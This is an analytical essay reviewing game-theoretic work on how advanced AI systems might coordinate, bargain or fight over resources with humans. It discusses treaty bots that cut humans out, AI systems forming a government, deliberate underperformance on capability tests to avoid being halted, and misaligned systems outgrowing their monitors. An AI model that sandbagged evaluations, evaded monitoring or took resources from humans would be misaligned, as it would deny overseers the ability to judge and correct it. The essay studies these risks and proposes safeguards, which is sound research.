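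Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company said on 10 November that it had met this threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and the future models it expected, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

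AI is therefore already speeding up AI research, but none of these statements gives a value for r. They describe a company that could still add chips and buy data, whereas Assadi's estimate is about what would happen if it couldn't. Even so, his estimate of 5 to 10 per cent seems harder to defend than it did in January. A decisive lead also might not require an explosion. Suppose one system doubles its capability every four months and its rivals double theirs every eight. If they start level, the leader is 8 times as capable as its rivals after two years and 64 times after four. The gap would grow this much only if the rivals failed to speed up too. METR assessed only one company, so its assessment doesn't show whether the gap between the leading developers is growing.

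Even a large lead might not be decisive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses whether powerful AI could let the United States dominate every other country, and stresses that this may be technically impossible. The leader would have to limit its rivals' ability to retaliate until it could bear the damage. Four weaker systems might still restrain a stronger one if each could wreck its power stations before losing a war. Governments could also try to keep the leaders close in capability, perhaps with devices built into chips to limit what a country's AI can do, but this technology may be several years away.

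### Systems that no longer need rules

Property rights save rivals the trouble of guarding everything they own. Suppose two systems have 50 units each, and each spends 10 on guarding against the other. If they merged into one system that pursued both goals equally, it could spend 50 units on each goal instead of 40, and it would need no rules about which half owned what. If all the systems merged, the main remaining effect of property rights would be to keep resources in human hands. Assadi accepts that AI systems with no coordination problems would have no reason to preserve property rights, because those rights exist to solve such problems.

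The systems could get much of the same benefit without merging by jointly building a treaty bot, an AI system that enforces their agreements. If the bot were reliable, the five systems could replace general rules with detailed contracts among themselves that leave humans out.

AI systems could also form a government. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* describes how this might happen in steps. AI systems might begin with strikes against the companies that employ them, then pool money for research that benefits them all. Later they might pay for a police force to protect them from rogue humans and rogue AI systems, and finally impose taxes. Such a police force would have no particular reason to protect humans from its own members.

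Assadi doubts that AI systems will coordinate this well. Bargaining theory describes two obstacles that even perfectly rational parties face, though people who expect perfect coordination often assume that only irrationality prevents it. A party may be unable to prove its strength without revealing the secrets behind it, and it may be unable to guarantee that it will keep a promise. Exchanging copies might not remove either obstacle, because neural networks are hard to interpret. If AI systems had to judge one another by past behaviour, they would still have reason to follow general rules.

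His worry about back doors in treaty bots justifies caution, but how much depends on what the bot controls. Suppose a system owns 100 units and would gain 2 as its share of human property. If it had to trust a bot with everything it owned, even a 2 per cent chance of losing it all through a back door would cancel the gain. But the five systems could build a bot that controlled only the division of human property. Each system could then lose at most the 2 units it had hoped to gain. Distrust would therefore do much more to deter a full merger than a narrow agreement to rob humans.

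Variety among AI systems might make protective norms less likely to break down. Assadi argues that if many kinds of system differ in how well they coordinate, the most skilled will find it harder to agree on a rule that only they have rights. Five systems descended from a single model would probably find it easier to trust one another and do without protective norms.

### Power that shifts faster than promises can bind

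Rules that AI systems adopted while humans were useful or dangerous might not last once humans are neither. This could create a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer some bargain to a fight, but at least one cannot trust the other to keep it. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell showed that commitment problems can cause wars between rational states, and Powell showed that this can happen even when each state knows exactly how strong the other is. Goldstein applies their work to humans and AI systems.

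Suppose again that a war would destroy a fifth of all resources. Humans with an even chance of winning can expect 40 per cent of the total from fighting. If their chance later falls to 5 per cent, the AI systems will accept no bargain that leaves humans more than 24 per cent. Suppose also that there are 100 units to divide now and 1,000 after this shift, and that the winner of a war now takes what is left in both periods. By fighting now, humans can expect 40 per cent of 1,100 units, or 440. Keeping the peace gets them at most all 100 units now and 240 later, or 340. Fighting is therefore better for them, even though an even split of everything would give both sides 550. The AI systems might sincerely offer that split today, but after the shift they would gain by going back on it.

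States have fought to prevent shifts in power. Goldstein cites Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the view of some historians and political scientists that Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from growing stronger. He expects the problem to be worse with AI, because more data and computing power make models more capable, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may improve themselves. Sudden shifts are more dangerous than gradual ones, which let the two sides adjust their bargain as they go. Some compromises would themselves shift power. AI systems would become weaker by accepting an off-switch and stronger if humans allowed them to improve themselves.

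Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems about as powerful as humanity, so it applies to the years before the opening case. The humans in that case can no longer start a war, and would have to live with a broken promise. But the five systems could still face a commitment problem with one another. If one were growing faster than the rest, the other four might attack it while they still could, with humans caught in the fighting.

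Such a war might have few limits. States often spare civilians and cities partly because they want their enemies to do the same. Goldstein observes that AI systems might have no civilians or cities, so they and humans would lack obvious similarities on which to base limits. He suggests giving AI systems physical territory to create such a similarity. In a war among the five systems, each might have no civilians of its own to protect, and so might lack this reason to spare humans.

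### Whether humans would stop in time

Mohseni models humans who foresee the shift in power and can prevent it. The model has two periods. In the first, humans and an AI system reach a bargain. Humans can then halt the transition to more capable and independent AI and keep those terms. If they don't, the two sides bargain again in the second period, with the AI system in a stronger position. Humans halt the transition if they expect the second bargain to be worse for them than the first.

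Halting the transition can hurt both humans and the AI system, because a more capable system might have produced enough to make everyone better off. In that case, the AI system would gain by promising humans a good share in advance, if it could make the promise binding. Mohseni concludes that people should build a mechanism to make such promises binding while they can still halt the transition. Later, they would have to bargain over the mechanism from a weaker position, and the system it had to restrain might be able to get around it.

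A system that cared enough about humans would not need the device, but the better the first bargain is for humans, the more the system would have to care. In the earlier calculations, a system with a capability κ of 10 and nearly all the bargaining power needed to give human welfare a weight α of 0.73 to leave humans a tenth of all resources. If the first bargain made humans as well off as they would later be with a fifth of all resources, they would have more to lose by letting the transition continue, and would do so only if α were at least 0.88.

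Humans also have to know when to halt an AI system. If they would halt any system that proved highly capable, a capable system gains by deliberately doing badly on their tests. In Mohseni's model, it does so if it loses less by pretending than the value of continuing multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. If continuing is worth 10 to the system and the test catches 70 per cent of pretenders, the system hides its ability when it would lose less than 3 by doing so. The calculation is the same for a system that cares about humans, so hiding ability doesn't prove bad intentions. If highly capable systems are rare enough, humans learn nothing from such tests about which ones to halt. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

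### How the strong could make their promises believable

Patell and Guest approach the commitment problem from the stronger party's side, asking how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as states. If the rivals expected to be destroyed, they might attack while they still could. An AI system trying to reassure humans, or other systems, would face much the same task.

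Sacrifices made now would not be enough to prove that a country will stay peaceful once it is strong. A peaceful country might give up a great deal to avoid an attack while it was still vulnerable, but a country that planned to conquer its rivals would give up at least as much, because it had more to gain from surviving until it was strong. Public promises are also weak, since a country that no longer needs the others has little reason to protect its reputation with them. Even a government that sincerely means to hold back may have different leaders, or the same leaders with new ambitions, by the time it can do as it likes.

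A deposit might work better. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The five systems could similarly keep some of their chips on one another's territory. If human property were worth 10 to a system and its deposit were worth 15, the system would lose more than it gained by taking the property, as long as the host was sure to act. But if economic growth made the property worth 100, the system would have to add to its deposit. Patell and Guest suggest increasing deposits as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

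A strong enough party could also take its deposit back from the host by force, though it would then have to attack the host and the victim at the same time. The arrangement would fail too if the host joined in the robbery. Humans could hold the deposits themselves, but they would then be guarding what a system planning to rob them would need to seize first.

The most ambitious proposal is to build AI systems that cannot or will not help with conquest. To protect humans for long, each system would also have to refuse to help build a successor that lacks the same restraint. Patell and Guest say that developers don't yet know how to control one system's behaviour this reliably, let alone the behaviour of many generations. If nobody could remove the restraint, any mistake in it would also be permanent.

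They are more hopeful about cases where rivals are unsure whether such overwhelming power is possible, or whether the United States would abuse it. A modest increase in trust might then be enough to prevent an attack. Rivals might also need reassurance only until they caught up. Humans would not catch up with AI systems that keep improving, so they would need reassurance indefinitely.

### Selection against generosity

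Even if every existing AI system kept a promise to protect weaker parties, the norm could break down if later systems ignored it and spread faster. Mohseni models a population of AI systems in which each grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. Aligned systems leave humans a share of their resources, while misaligned ones keep everything. Unless someone penalises the misaligned systems, they grow faster and gradually take over without attacking anybody.

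The penalty can be any loss, such as when a developer retires a misaligned system or its customers leave. The expected sanction is the chance of detection multiplied by the fraction of resources that a detected system loses. Aligned systems can keep up with misaligned ones only if the expected sanction is at least as large as the share that aligned systems leave to humans. If that share is 0.1, and monitors catch 40 per cent of misaligned systems and take half of what each caught system has, the expected sanction is 0.2, which is more than 0.1, so misaligned systems die out.

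But if AI systems run the world, they may also be the monitors. Mohseni assumes that misaligned monitors report nobody, so the expected sanction falls as misalignment spreads.

| Misaligned share of the population | Expected sanction | A misaligned system keeps | An aligned system keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

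The tipping point comes when misaligned systems make up 1 − 0.1/0.2, or half, of the population. Below it, they lose more to sanctions than they save by giving humans nothing, so their share shrinks. Above it, their share grows, which further weakens monitoring and speeds up their growth. If the five systems in the opening case were equals that monitored one another, protection could survive two defections but not three.

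The tipping point depends on how much the norm demands and how often monitors catch misaligned systems. If aligned systems left humans only 0.02, misaligned ones would gain so little by comparison that they could take over only after reaching 90 per cent of the population. A modest norm may therefore last longer than a generous one. If misaligned systems instead became twice as good at hiding, so that monitors caught only 20 per cent of them, the expected sanction would start at 0.1. The tipping point would then be zero, so the first few misaligned systems could begin the collapse.

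No one has observed this process in a real population of AI systems, and it depends on whether the systems that keep the most also multiply the most. Mohseni acknowledges that developers choose which models to copy and which to retire, which makes AI development more like animal breeding than natural selection. Developers who favoured aligned systems could reverse the trend. But his model leaves out imitation. Vaid's experiments suggest that agents also copy cheating from their neighbours, so misalignment could spread faster than it would through growth alone.

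Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch, so that the number of monitors would not shrink as misalignment spread. Humans are the obvious candidates, but they may be unable to catch systems much cleverer than themselves. They might catch more with the help of AI monitors that do not compete for resources and that come from several developers, though someone would still have to check that these monitors stayed honest.

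### Losses that break no rule

Humans could also lose nearly everything even if every AI system kept the rules. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues, in Mohseni's account, that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human labour and thought. As AI takes over this work, these institutions lose one of their reasons to serve people, even if nobody intends harm.

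A government may have less reason to protect its citizens if it no longer depends on taxing their wages. Suppose a government raises 60 per cent of its revenue from wage taxes. If it treats workers so badly that they strike or leave, it may be unable to pay its own staff. Once AI systems do nearly all the work, wages might provide 2 per cent of revenue and AI companies most of the rest. Humans could still vote, but a minister choosing between cheap power for homes and cheap power for data centres would know that favouring homes put the budget at risk. There is some evidence for this from oil-rich states. Mohseni cites research by the political scientist Michael Ross to support the claim that states that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them.

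Rising prices could impoverish a household just as quietly, even if everyone paid for whatever they took. Suppose the household lives on dividends that grow by 5 per cent a year and spends a fifth of them on food, energy and rent. If AI systems bid up these prices by 8 per cent a year, the same purchases will take its whole income after about 57 years, although its wealth will have grown sixteenfold on paper.

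Third-party enforcement is little help here, because it depends on there being a violator to boycott or a first victim whose treatment makes others fear they will be next. States have often let small seizures of territory pass because none seemed worth a war, and a household outbid for electricity would not even have a seizure to protest. If ten thousand AI systems had each bid slightly more, the others could not say which of them to punish, and they probably would not want to, since they had all been bidding too.

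To make the loss easier to notice, Mohseni recommends monitoring both AI systems' capabilities and how much they still depend on humans for needs such as labour, chips and power. If that dependence were falling quickly, humans would know they were about to lose their leverage, even if wages and share prices were still rising.

The systems could also agree to guarantee humans a certain outcome, such as a tenth of all energy. Whenever the human share fell below that, each system would contribute to a levy in proportion to its size, and nobody would have to find out who had caused the shortfall. Refusing to contribute would break a public rule, so the others could identify and exclude any system that did. But they would have to adopt the levy while humans still had something to offer in return, which might be before the shortfall began, when few people saw the need for it.
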